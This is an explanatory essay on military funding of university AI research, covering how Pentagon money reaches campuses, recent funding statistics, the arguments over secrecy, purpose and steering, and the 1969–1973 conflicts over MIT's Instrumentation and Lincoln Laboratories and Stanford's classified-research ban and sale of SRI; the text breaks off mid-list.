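# Military-Funded AI Research at Universities: Lessons from Cold War Campus Conflicts

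## What does military money pay for in university AI research?

Military-funded university research is scientific and engineering work that professors, students and laboratory staff do with money from a defence ministry. In the United States, this is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. The funding grew large in the Second World War, when the government placed much of its radar and atomic-bomb research with universities, and it continued through the Cold War. It supported the early development of computing and artificial intelligence, and the first university AI laboratories relied heavily on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA).

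During the Vietnam War, students and professors on several campuses demanded an end to military funding of university research. Some universities gave up laboratories, some banned secret work, and Congress limited what the Pentagon could fund. AI has revived the argument. In *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, an article for the Association of American Universities, Pyati lists military uses that include recognising targets, managing supplies and operating autonomous weapons. Few university AI projects have such direct uses. Military money pays for research ranging from mathematics to submarine sonar, and the terms of the funding vary as widely.

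### How the money reaches a campus

A grant to a professor is the least restrictive of the common arrangements. The professor proposes a research question to a military research office, such as the Office of Naval Research, and the grant pays for doctoral students, computing and some of the professor's time. The office receives progress reports but does not expect a product. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the university may own any inventions its people make with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. The researchers normally publish their results openly.

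Under a Pentagon contract, the university agrees to a statement of work, a timetable and a list of deliverables, which in AI are usually software, data, test results or a prototype. The university can still own its inventions, but the government normally gets very broad rights to use, copy and share software and technical data that it fully paid for. Some contracts also require researchers to get the sponsor's approval before publishing.

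Some military money reaches universities through subcontracts from defence companies. The company wins the main contract, hires a university group for part of the work and passes down many of the Pentagon's conditions, sometimes adding its own. Federal rules let the university keep its inventions and forbid the company to demand them as a condition of the subcontract. The company may still review papers before release and keep its own designs and data confidential, so the academics may see only their piece of the system. This money is easy to miss from outside, but the statistics centre of the National Science Foundation (NSF) includes it in its yearly survey of university research. The survey's description lists federal funds that a university receives as a subrecipient (NCSES, 2025).

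A special laboratory is a large laboratory that a university runs for a government sponsor, apart from its teaching departments. Full-time engineers do most of the work, and the sponsor assigns them tasks under a long-term agreement. Some, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are federally funded research and development centres, which NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* defines as privately operated organisations that the federal government exclusively or substantially finances. The other main legal form is the University Affiliated Research Center, of which the Pentagon has 15. One is the Applied Research Laboratories at the University of Texas at Austin, whose sonar is aboard every US Navy submarine, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). A university may hold patents from such a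 laboratory, but the sponsor has broad rights to the results and decides who sees them, which often means only people with a security clearance.

Fellowships fund a person rather than a project. The National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship covers a doctoral student's tuition and living costs and requires no military service. The Defense Department's SMART scholarship requires students to work for the department as civilians afterwards. Federal law bars agencies from claiming rights to inventions that students make under educational awards like these, and fellows publish as other students do. Faculty fellowships, such as the Vannevar Bush award for basic research, work much like generous grants and follow the same ownership rules.

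Three terms describe who may see research, however it is funded. Classified research is work the government has made secret. Only people with a clearance may see it, which in practice excludes nearly all foreign students. Restricted research is not secret but carries limits on publication or on who may take part. These limits may come from a contract clause, from export controls (US laws on sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the US), or from the rules for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which its holders must protect. Fundamental research is open, and US policy defines it as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely.

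### From theory to prototype

The Pentagon also sorts its research budget by how close the work is to use. The first three categories are basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3). Later categories cover the engineering of weapons and equipment.

Basic research seeks understanding without a specific product in mind. The standard AI example is the early work on neural networks. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to train these networks by backpropagation, which passes a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts each connection to reduce them. Pyati credits sustained support from the Pentagon and two civilian agencies for the work of Hinton, Rumelhart and their collaborator James McClelland.

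Applied research addresses a military need but does not develop a particular system. In DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, for example, teams including one led by Intel and Georgia Tech looked for general defences against doctored images that cause recognition systems to misidentify objects. Advanced technology development involves building prototypes and testing them with intended users. One example is DART, an AI planning tool that DARPA developed and the military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War.

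Universities receive a much larger share of the money at the beginning of this sequence than at the end. They get nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money, according to *Enhancing National Security and Protecting the Homeland*, a brochure from The Science Coalition, an association of research universities. Of the $70.6 billion that the Pentagon committed to developing major systems in fiscal year 2025, businesses received $44.1 billion and universities $962 million, or 1.4%, according to preliminary figures in NCSES's *Table 37. Preliminary federal obligations for experimental development*. A campus that takes Pentagon money is therefore much more likely to be doing early research than building a weapon. The special laboratories are the main exception.

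### How much, and to whom

According to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), American universities spent $10.2 billion of Pentagon money on research in fiscal year 2024, 12.5% more than the year before and about double the 2014 figure, without adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon supplied 16% of all federal money for university research, compared with 55% from the health department. The NSF, the main civilian sponsor of general science, supplied more than the Pentagon in 2014, but by 2024 the Pentagon supplied 42% more than the NSF.

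The Pentagon's share is much larger in computing. Universities spent $1.15 billion of its money on computer and information sciences in 2024, 44% of the $2.6 billion they spent from all federal agencies. Businesses paid for $188 million, about a sixth as much as the Pentagon. These figures include computing research other than AI, and they leave out much AI research that is counted under engineering. NCSES warns that its fields do not always match a university's departments. Berkeley reported only $19,000 of Pentagon money in computer science and $31.9 million in engineering, probably because its computer scientists share a department with its electrical engineers.

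The money is concentrated at a few universities. The table shows how much Pentagon money the five largest recipients and four others with well-known AI research spent in 2024, in millions of dollars. The figures come from NCSES's *Table 24. Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

| University | All fields | Computer and information sciences | Main special laboratory for the Pentagon |
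|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 1,835 | 228 | Applied Physics Laboratory (included) |
| Georgia Tech | 922 | 168 | Georgia Tech Research Institute (included) |
| Uniformed Services University | 470 | 0 | None; it is the military's own medical school |
| Penn State | 397 | 63 | Applied Research Laboratory (included) |
| Texas at Austin | 249 | 43 | Applied Research Laboratories (included) |
| Southern California | 137 | 94 | Institute for Creative Technologies (included) |
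| MIT | 135 | 33 | Lincoln Laboratory (not included) |
| Carnegie Mellon | 107 | 60 | Software Engineering Institute (not included) |
| Stanford | 99 | 6 | None |

Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech together account for 27% of the total and 34% of the computing money. The ranking depends partly on which laboratories are counted. NCSES surveys federally funded centres separately, so MIT ranks thirteenth without Lincoln Laboratory, while Johns Hopkins ranks first with its Applied Physics Laboratory, which spent $2.55 billion from all sources in 2024. Universities also differ in how much they depend on the Pentagon. It supplied 76% of Georgia Tech's federal research money and 51% of Johns Hopkins's, according to NCSES's *Table 18. Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, but less than 8% of the University of Michigan's.

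Individual universities have reported further growth since then. Texas at Austin spent $393 million of Pentagon money in fiscal year 2025, 58% more than in 2024, and moved up to fourth place. Penn State (2026) reported that its Pentagon funding rose by $43.8 million in the year to mid-2026 and that spending at its Applied Research Laboratory rose by $48.2 million. Penn State's growth evidently came from the laboratory and not from the teaching departments.

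### Three objections and the usual replies

Opponents of military research on campus have made three separate complaints since the 1960s. People often treat them as the same complaint, although one can apply to a project when the others don't.

One complaint is that the work is secret. Scholars are supposed to publish so that others can check their work, but outsiders cannot check classified results. Students cannot put those results in an ordinary thesis, tenure committees without clearances cannot judge them, and foreign colleagues cannot join the research. The objection is to secrecy rather than weapons, so it would apply equally to a secret project on crop disease.

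Another objection is that the purpose is wrong. Someone who thinks a university should not help to kill people, or should not help in a particular war, will object to a target-recognition project even if all its code is public. Publication may make it worse, since more armies can then use the result. But it is hard to say what a project is for. Pyati stresses that the pioneers of neural networks had no clear military application in mind and could not have predicted the later ones, which is a good reason to doubt that a committee could have screened their work by purpose. Pyati also traces a line from their ideas to today's military AI, which is a reason to doubt that calling work "basic research" keeps a professor from contributing to war.

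The remaining complaint is that the money steers what gets studied. On this view, every funded project may be open and harmless, but harm comes from neglecting questions that no one would pay to study. A 44% share of federal computing money gives the Pentagon the means to shape a field, but does not prove that it has done so, since professors may have wanted to study the same subjects anyway. The neural-network case is some evidence against steering, because the Pentagon supported work with no evident use to it, but the case is a famous success chosen by a defender of the system. The sponsor's influence can also reach beyond the projects it funds. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that by October 2026 some universities had cut research links abroad because of a Pentagon order, which told 30 universities to examine their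 foreign partnerships or risk losing federal money. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) described the threat as falling on institutions that work with organisations on the official Section 1286 list.

Defenders of military funding reply that a democracy needs an army and the army needs good science. Abigail Robbins, who heads The Science Coalition, made this case in Defense One's *Don't cut this key driver of technological advantage*, adding that the grants train people the defence sector will later hire. The argument is strongest for basic research, where the Pentagon has no supplier comparable to universities. It is much weaker for weapons engineering, which companies already do on a far larger scale than universities.

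A second reply is that a ban violates academic freedom by imposing the majority's conscience on a professor who believes in national defence and wants to work on it. This is a serious answer to the complaint about purpose, but a weaker defence of secret work, because academic freedom is largely the freedom to publish and be criticised, which a classified project takes away.

The third reply is that military research benefits civilians, and GPS is the usual example. Robbins cites studies that put the return on federal research at between 30% and 100%, and The Science Coalition claims up to $10 for every dollar of university defence research, a looser figure that counts jobs and start-ups. Both figures come from an association whose members receive the money. The first also covers federal research in general, so it doesn't show whether a civilian agency could have produced the same benefits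 with the same money. Congress might not give a civilian agency that money, however. In early 2025 the government issued termination or stop-work orders for 145 grants at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and it later reversed about a third of them after appeals or lawsuits. The university's spending of Pentagon money rose over the same fiscal year, according to UW–Madison News' *UW–Madison ranked 7th among all American research universities* (2026).

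Each remedy that universities and Congress have tried addresses only some of these complaints. A ban on classified research addresses secrecy, but a professor may still publish work on missile guidance. A rule against weapons projects addresses the purpose of research, but a university that adopts one can still get most of its computing money from the Pentagon for other subjects. If a university hands a laboratory to an independent owner, it stops running the weapons work, but that work may continue unchanged a mile away. A law that limits the Pentagon to funding research with a military use does nothing about secrecy and ties the choice of subjects more closely to the Pentagon's needs.

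## Why did MIT give up one weapons laboratory and keep the other?

In 1973, MIT gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles, and it became an independent corporation. MIT had first tried conversion, or keeping a military laboratory but moving its work to civilian problems. It kept a second laboratory, which worked on missile defence and had built radar for use in Vietnam.

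The Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory together accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on all research in fiscal year 1969. Time's *Universities*, an article from autumn 1969, reported that MIT had received $108 million from the Pentagon the previous year, more than any other university. Only $17 million of it paid for research on campus, which was generally not secret. Most of the rest went to the two laboratories.

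### Missile guidance and jungle radar

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT aeronautics professor, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s and still ran it in 1969, from buildings near the campus in Cambridge. It specialised in inertial guidance, which steers a vehicle without any signal from outside. Gyroscopes sense changes in direction, accelerometers sense changes in speed, and a computer uses these measurements to track the vehicle's position from a known starting point. An enemy cannot jam such a system, so it suits missiles as well as spacecraft. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag), the laboratory's own history, recounts that its engineers adapted the sensing unit of the Polaris submarine missile, with minor changes, to guide the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. At the peak of the Apollo programme, half of the laboratory's more than 2,000 employees worked on NASA contracts.

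Protesters concentrated on the guidance system for Poseidon, the Navy missile that succeeded Polaris. Poseidon could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Critics argued that this would speed up the arms race, and that arms control would become much harder once the Navy had tested such a missile successfully. The laboratory designed the guidance system, built prototypes, tested them in flight and then gave industry the drawings for mass production.

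Lincoln Laboratory was in suburban Lexington, beside an Air Force base. By the late 1960s the Pentagon supplied 98% of its money, according to *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011), a history that draws on the records of MIT's own inquiry. Many of the laboratory's researchers worked on missile defence, studying the radar and optical traces that warheads and decoys leave as they fall through the atmosphere, so that a defence could tell them apart. Others designed decoys and jammers to help American missiles get through a Soviet defence. For Vietnam, Lincoln developed radar that could detect people moving under dense foliage, and a mobile set went there to protect an American camp.

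### The research stoppage of March 4, 1969

In November 1968 three young MIT physicists, Joel Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl, proposed that scientists stop their research for a day to protest the war and the military use of science. They took a draft statement to physics professors, who rewrote it and found other signers. The 48 faculty sponsors included Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum, two prominent early AI researchers.

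The students and professors soon fell out. *March 4* (Allen, 1970), a published record of that day's talks, includes an account by Murray Eden, one of the professors. In January the students drafted an open letter urging Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's new science adviser, to build university ties with civilian departments instead of the Defense Department. Most of the professors on the planning committee thought the letter raised side issues and refused to commit the other signers to it. Two students then spoke to a *Boston Globe* reporter with no professor present, and some professors thought the resulting story distorted the purpose of the day. Both quarrels reflected a disagreement about MIT itself. Some students saw the university as at least a passive observer of injustice and did not much mind disrupting it, while the professors were very reluctant to put it at risk, even symbolically.

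The students and professors agreed to run separate sessions. The students kept the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), which wanted MIT to stop taking Pentagon research money and to convert its special laboratories. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its founding statement opposed missile defence and enlarging the nuclear arsenal. It also called for research to turn from military technology towards environmental and social problems, but made no demand about MIT's laboratories.

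On the day of the stoppage, the 1,200-seat auditorium was often full, but most laboratories worked much as usual. Eden had not expected the stoppage to hurt the war effort, because the companies that supplied the war would carry on. The talks did produce a practical argument for converting laboratories to civilian work. Ronald Probstein described how the staff of MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had taken up pollution, desalination and medical problems. In 1966 the laboratory held $300,000 in defence contracts for research related to missile re-entry and space exploration. By 1969 its outside contracts had doubled, and defence supplied only 35% of the money. If the total was then about $600,000, defence still paid for about $210,000, so the laboratory had changed its balance mainly by adding civilian work.

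Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review of the *March 4* book, disputes that March 4 led to MIT's later loss of the Instrumentation Laboratory. It says the administration seriously considered forcing the laboratory out only after students tried to storm its building later that spring. The laboratory's history describes a milder spring, in which Draper met an April march and invited some of the students to lunch, and the march became an open-air discussion. In both accounts, the pressure on MIT came in the weeks after March 4, when protesters went to the laboratory itself.

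### The Pounds panel

On April 21 SACC asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. He refused and appointed a review panel under William Pounds, dean of MIT's business school. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records*, the panel was to weigh how the laboratories affected MIT's duty to education and research and its "service to the nation". The members included engineering professors, staff from both laboratories, students and a former MIT president, Julius Stratton. Two were well-known opponents of the war: Jonathan Kabat, a graduate student and SACC organiser, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who flew in each week from Oxford, where he was lecturing. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel met.

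Managers of the Instrumentation Laboratory told the panel that stopping work on Poseidon would achieve little, because Raytheon and General Electric would continue the multiple-warhead research at a higher cost. But the laboratory's deputy director, Roger Woodbury, estimated that without the laboratory, industry might have needed another two decades to make the same advances in inertial guidance. If both claims were right, a university's refusal makes the most difference early, when few others can do the work, and the least once a system reaches the prototype stage.

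Lincoln's staff argued that their tie to MIT let them tell the Pentagon things it did not want to hear. They cited Sentinel, a planned missile-defence system whose weaknesses they had shown to the Defense Department and White House advisers. Chomsky replied that a laboratory where the Pentagon paid for everything and everyone needed a security clearance would have only a limited range of opinion, though he did not doubt the staff's honesty or competence.

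By Bridger's count, 173 letters to the panel defended the laboratories or the existing arrangements and 25 opposed them, though more than a hundred people had signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement. A union representing 860 laboratory employees threatened to seek an injunction if MIT cut back the research.

In its first report, at the end of May, the panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories and shift them towards civilian research. It wanted less secrecy and closer links with teaching, but did not call for a permanent ban on classified research. It called for an immediate end to the Poseidon work and said the laboratories should not build prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. It also criticised Lincoln's people-detecting radar, which it thought the military should have taken over once it was ready for testing. Under the panel's plan, a standing committee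 of professors, students, administrators and laboratory staff would advise the president on new contracts.

Chomsky signed the report but added his own statement. The majority had said that MIT should not make collective judgements about military policy. Chomsky answered that MIT already made one whenever it accepted a weapons contract. He wanted to forbid work on offensive weapons and counter-insurgency, and to authorise a committee to review every contract above $50,000. He wanted MIT to keep the laboratories because it would lose control over them if it gave them up. Many activists agreed, although MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week Eight Reading Guide* (2019) says SACC had called for either divestment or conversion.

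The panel also disagreed about vertical take-off aircraft, another Instrumentation Laboratory project. Time reported that the majority approved of the work because the aircraft could speed up travel between cities and were far from production. Chomsky expected governments to use them mainly to put down uprisings in countries under American influence. Both predictions were plausible, and the panel could not have settled the disagreement with a rule about prototypes.

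In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the recommendations. By then the governing body's executive committee had adopted a narrower rule, under which MIT would take on no new obligations to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons" but could still advance technology with defence uses.

### Why conversion failed

Money was the first obstacle. At the faculty meeting, Johnson said it was uncertain whether MIT could find enough and that, if it couldn't, it might have to cut its ties with the laboratories, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense*. Any large sum would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. The best-known offer was a $1 million grant from the Ford Foundation, enough to cover about a week of work at the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had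 spent about $53 million in 1967.

A leaked memo by Charles Miller, a civil engineer whom Johnson had chosen to replace Draper as director, showed that MIT was struggling to pay for the civilian laboratory it already had. Sternhell (1969), in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, reported that Miller had warned Johnson against giving a "misleading illusion" of converting the weapons laboratory while the Urban Systems Laboratory, MIT's main centre for civilian research, was $500,000 short. Activists called the memo proof that conversion was a fraud. Miller denied this and said there was more than one way to reach the goal.

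The staff and their director were a second obstacle. Draper had no objection to a new laboratory for urban problems, but he asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research* quoted the remark and described his departure as a retirement, but Draper told reporters that MIT had fired him. Earlier that year, 236 of his employees had signed a petition supporting the Poseidon programme. They were guidance specialists who believed in their work, and many had links with defence companies that might hire them. Unlike Probstein's colleagues, who had chosen to change their subjects, the Instrumentation Laboratory's staff were under orders to do so.

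Then the new review committee began to hold up contracts. Its chairman was John Sheehan, a chemist who had sponsored the March 4 protest. Its criteria included a project's value for teaching, its national importance, its possible civilian uses and how closely it was tied to a particular weapon. Laboratory staff nicknamed it the "Morals Committee", while SACC complained that it met in private and gave students only two of its ten seats. In *A Report from the Front*, an article about the MIT dispute, Brooks (1973) asked whether such control should belong to the teaching staff by vote, the administration, or everyone in the university, including clerical and custodial workers. The committee's hardest case was the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile. The laboratory wanted to design it and considered the work vital to its future. The committee doubted that the proposal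 met the new standard, and the decision dragged on.

The protests had become rougher. In November 1969 about 375 demonstrators blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours, until several hundred police officers dispersed them. Faculty opinion began to move towards divestment. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, who worked in the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory that had been the model for conversion, told a faculty meeting that he favoured divestment. He argued that if more laboratories converted, they would compete harder for the same scarce civilian money, and the Pentagon's contracts would hardly change.

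Johnson ended the trial in May, seven months after the faculty vote. He said he had no right to damage the laboratory by imposing "a restriction that neither the laboratory nor its contractors are willing to accept". His explanation is fair to the staff and shows how weak MIT's position was. The university could refuse the Navy's money, but the laboratory needed that money to stay the same size. Because no one supplied generous civilian funding, the trial did not show whether conversion could work with it.

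### One laboratory leaves, the other stays

Johnson decided that Lincoln complied with the rule against developing operational weapons and that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed the Draper Laboratory, did not. Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, said Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware", according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. Bridger adds two likely reasons. Lincoln had a reputation as a critic of missile defence, while the Draper Laboratory designed guidance for an unpopular weapon. Lincoln was also miles from campus, so MIT could keep its classified work there, out of sight of most protesters. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) still recommended keeping classified work off campus.

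The rule was based on how close a project was to a finished weapon, not how close it was to the war. Lincoln's radar had gone to Vietnam, while Poseidon was a nuclear missile that was never fired there. A student who objected only to the Vietnam War had at least as much reason to protest in Lexington as in Cambridge.

Separation took three years. The Draper Laboratory first became a division of MIT with its own board, which Hill chaired. His team considered selling it to its employees, using their retirement fund as capital, or merging it into a large defence contractor. Stanford had meanwhile decided to sell its research institute to the institute itself (Leslie, 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*). MIT chose to make its laboratory an independent non-profit corporation, which let it keep advising the government without a manufacturer's interest in the result. John Foster, the Pentagon's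 research director, helped transfer the contracts. Hill brought Draper back as temporary president, and the laboratory became independent on July 1, 1973.

### Did the weapons work stop?

The laboratory's weapons work continued during and after the transition. The Navy made the laboratory responsible for the Trident I guidance system in 1971, while the laboratory was still legally a division of MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. In 1983 the Air Force first flew its Peacekeeper missile, with guidance the laboratory had designed, and the laboratory began full-scale development of guidance for Trident II. Fifty years after the separation, the laboratory's president wrote, "National security is our mission", in Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023).

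It is harder to say whether the work shrank. Bridger mentions some staff cuts after the separation, and the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* gives a peak of about 2,000 employees and a later figure of around 1,400. But half of the peak staff had worked for NASA, and the Apollo programme was over, so the fall in numbers does not show that missile work declined.

The Draper Laboratory also stayed near MIT, opening a large new building close to the campus in 1976. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, a 1980 *Harvard Crimson* article, that according to the laboratory's annual report for 1979, a third of its directors had ties to MIT and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in a year. MIT's catalogue told students that the laboratory worked on guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while the annual report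 named Trident I and cruise missiles. A group of local residents handed out leaflets at the building every Monday.

MIT lost its power to refuse the laboratory's projects when the laboratory became independent. MIT had used that power sparingly before 1969. Time reported that administrators exercised almost no control over the special laboratories, though the vice president responsible for them told the Pounds panel that they had turned down chemical and biological weapons research and intelligence work. Sheehan's committee then made the power effective for a few months. After independence, the laboratory answered to its own board, and its history lists easier decision-making among the benefits of leaving MIT. Local opponents had to try other means, such as a "Nuclear Free Cambridge" ballot initiative, which voters rejected by 60% to 40% in 1983.

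Critics of divestment had predicted much of this. In a June 1969 editorial, the *New York Times* warned that a spin-off would strengthen the military-industrial complex and weaken university scientists' influence on military policy. Leslie later concluded, in a line Bridger quotes, that "in every way that mattered, nothing had changed except on paper".

That verdict is right about the missiles but too sweeping about the university. Some moderate professors and students did not object to weapons research as such, but thought it did not belong in a university. The formal separation mattered to them because MIT no longer employed the missile designers, signed their contracts or lent them its name. Divestment also spared the staff a conversion they did not want and MIT could not fund. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written by opponents of military research, describes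 another benefit of the period's reforms. For a time, they either took military work out of universities or made its connection with them more obvious, and so easier to scrutinise.

Lincoln's later history is a test of the claim that MIT would have had more influence if it had kept the Draper Laboratory. After a brief move into health and energy research in the 1970s, Lincoln turned back towards military work. In the early 1980s about a quarter of its budget came from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Its government contract brought in $155 million in fiscal year 1982, and MIT expected about $196 million the next year, according to an article reposted by Science and Revolution (2018). In 1986 a second MIT panel found that Lincoln had not met the Pounds panel's goals for civilian research and education. MIT's provost, John Deutch, conceded that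 the plan to broaden Lincoln's work "has just not worked out", and blamed priorities in Washington. MIT took no steps to divest Lincoln.

MIT therefore had the right to influence the work of a laboratory it kept, but it lacked the money to change that work. Sheehan's committee delayed a missile contract at the Instrumentation Laboratory, but the delay threatened the laboratory's survival, and MIT gave it up rather than let it shrink. MIT kept formal authority over Lincoln for decades without pressing for changes that would have forced the same choice, and the Pentagon's priorities continued to shape the work there.

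## What did Stanford's ban on classified research change?

Stanford's ban on classified research ended about $2 million of secret contracts, but most of the university's other Pentagon work continued. The Faculty Senate, an elected assembly of professors, passed the ban on April 24, 1969. It covered research at the university but not at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate corporation that the university owned. On May 13 the trustees voted to part with SRI without limiting its later work, and classified research continued there. Stanford gave up its military institute without first trying the conversion that failed at MIT, where a review panel had also declined to recommend banning classified research on campus.

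### How professors defended secret contracts

In May 1966, after news that the CIA had secretly paid for work at other universities, students and professors began asking about confidential research at Stanford. The administration admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had run a CIA study of electronic communications and surveillance for eight years and also held classified contracts with the armed services. According to Leslie, the engineers had always known about this work, but its extent shocked the rest of the university. Fifty people picketed the administration's offices, and the president, Wallace Sterling, demanded a full account.

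Frederick Terman, who as dean of engineering had built up Stanford's electronics research with military money, replied that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to accept classified work. He added that Harvard, which had a public ban, let its professors do secret research as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. William Rambo of the electronics laboratories said that security rules shut out hardly anyone, since virtually all the professors and a third of the students there held clearances. But by his own figure, two-thirds of the students could not have joined a classified project.

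A faculty subcommittee spent the next year surveying the secret contracts. In its September 1967 report, it found little evidence that they had damaged academic values and largely endorsed the existing arrangements. It also defended letting students work on the contracts, arguing that it would be paternalistic to hold students to a standard that professors would not accept for themselves.

The thesis records gave the subcommittee some support. *At the Hands of the Radicals* (Lyman, 2009), an extract from the memoir of Stanford's provost in those years, counts 582 doctoral and engineering theses in electrical engineering between 1950 and 1965. Only 19 were classified, and more than half of those dated from the Korean War. But in 1968 classified work accounted for almost 35% of the research money in electronics.

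Other universities were already becoming less willing to accept classified research. *Scholars and Secrecy* (Carlson, 1967), a *Wall Street Journal* report, described a poll of about 300 colleges in which "a good many" without a previous policy were starting to restrict secret contracts.

### Nine days in the Applied Electronics Laboratory

On April 3, 1969, about 700 people from Students for a Democratic Society, the leading radical student organisation, and allied groups agreed to demand an end to all classified research at Stanford and at SRI. They also demanded that both stop work on chemical weapons and counter-insurgency, whether classified or not.

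Six days later some 400 students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the university's classified research took place. They opened a child-care centre in one room and used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of its contracts. According to a summary of a university press release in A3M Reunion, an online archive of the movement's papers, the occupiers debated whether to take classified files and decided not to touch them. They left on April 18, after the new president, Kenneth Pitzer, threatened to suspend them. He then closed the building for a week, even to its staff.

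That day about 8,000 people attended an outdoor rally and voted overwhelmingly to commend the protesters for drawing attention to the research. Joseph Pettit, the engineering dean, tried to prevent a harsher rule by announcing that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end its existing ones as soon as possible. The Senate passed its own rule anyway, in a mood that Rambo called "near hysteria".

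Lyman thought the ban passed because two groups wanted it for different reasons. Some professors believed a university should not do research it could not discuss openly, while opponents of the war wanted to hamper the war effort. The occupation probably determined when the ban passed, since professors had heard the case for openness in 1966 and 1967 and had kept the contracts. Lyman believed most of the reforms of those years would have come without the protests, but more slowly. His own house was attacked during the unrest, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the protesters achieved.

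The protesters saw at once that they had won only part of what they wanted. On the day of the vote they issued a statement, listed by A3M Reunion, pointing out that some objectionable research was not classified. Their proposed guidelines, which they printed inside the occupied laboratory, concerned the purpose of research. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces a passage that calls for ending war research and turning Stanford and SRI into a centre for peaceful science.

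### What the rule forbade

The Senate resolved that "no program of research that requires secrecy" should take place at Stanford, apart from listed exceptions. Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969) contains the resolution in its current wording, which dates from 2016. A project requires secrecy if the university could not freely publish every document that establishes it, if an outside sponsor is likely to hold back publication for more than 90 days, or if anyone on the team would need access to confidential data to take a full part in the intellectually significant work.

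The Senate also kept, with amendments, some rules the faculty had adopted in September 1967. As they now read, a student cannot earn a degree with a secret thesis, and work that the full Advisory Board cannot examine does not count towards a professor's appointment or promotion. Stanford may not sign a research contract that stops it from disclosing the contract's existence, its general subject, the sponsor or the results.

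Under these tests, an unclassified contract also breaks the rule if it lets the sponsor veto publication. This already mattered when the Senate voted, because a Stanford official had told Carlson that the Pentagon and other agencies were trying harder to put rights of review into contracts that would not normally be secret.

The rule let professors take Pentagon money for any purpose, including weapons, as long as the contract, data and results stayed open. It also appears to have let them do secret work elsewhere, since the promotion clause withholds credit for work that colleagues cannot inspect but does not forbid professors to do it as outside consultants. Stanford could therefore end up in the position that Terman had mocked at Harvard. An undated protest leaflet listed by A3M Reunion predicted that if SRI separated from the university, professors from the occupied laboratory might consult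 for it.

### Where the secret contracts went

The Stanford Electronics Laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rule, and dozens of professors, research associates and graduate students depended on them. Many researchers talked about leaving with their projects. By the autumn the Systems Techniques Laboratory, where students had protested, had closed. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts and another $300,000 in overhead, and six more went into business for themselves.

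So at least 40% of the banned work by value continued a couple of miles from campus, at an institute that Stanford had decided to sell but had not yet handed over. The rest is harder to trace. Some may have gone with the six who started businesses, and other contracts may have run out.

The loss was small compared with Stanford's other military work. The university held $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969, and the banned contracts made up about an eighth of that. Students who later examined every Pentagon contract at Stanford found $14.1 million active in February 1971. The two totals may not measure exactly the same thing, but the $2.3 million drop is close to the value of the secret contracts, which suggests that Stanford lost little military work besides its classified research.

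In October 1969, the *Palo Alto Times* reported that Stanford might lift the ban, according to the index of faculty papers at A3M Reunion. The ban has nevertheless lasted 57 years.

### The sale of the Stanford Research Institute

Stanford's trustees founded SRI in 1946 to do research for companies in the western states. Commercial clients did not cover its costs, and about $600,000 in advances from the university kept it going until a new director pursued military contracts. Its yearly revenue then rose from $2 million to $10 million within a few years. By 1965 government contracts supplied 82% of its revenue, with about 64% coming from the military. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff, while Stanford had 1,000 professors.

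In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million. SRI's contracts included controversial research on chemical weapons and on surveillance for counter-insurgency in Thailand. The Senate's ban did not apply to SRI because it was a separate corporation.

Stanford had appointed a committee in October 1968 to study its relationship with the institute. According to the Online Archive of California, the members were five professors, five students and two people whom the president chose. They disagreed over three options:

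- **Sale with moral covenants.** The majority wanted to sell SRI to itself, on terms that would forbid chemical weapons work, counter-insurgency and other "morally offensive" research.
- **Sale without covenants.** Some members thought such terms too hazy to enforce. They wanted Stanford to get the best price and spend the money where it would do the most good.
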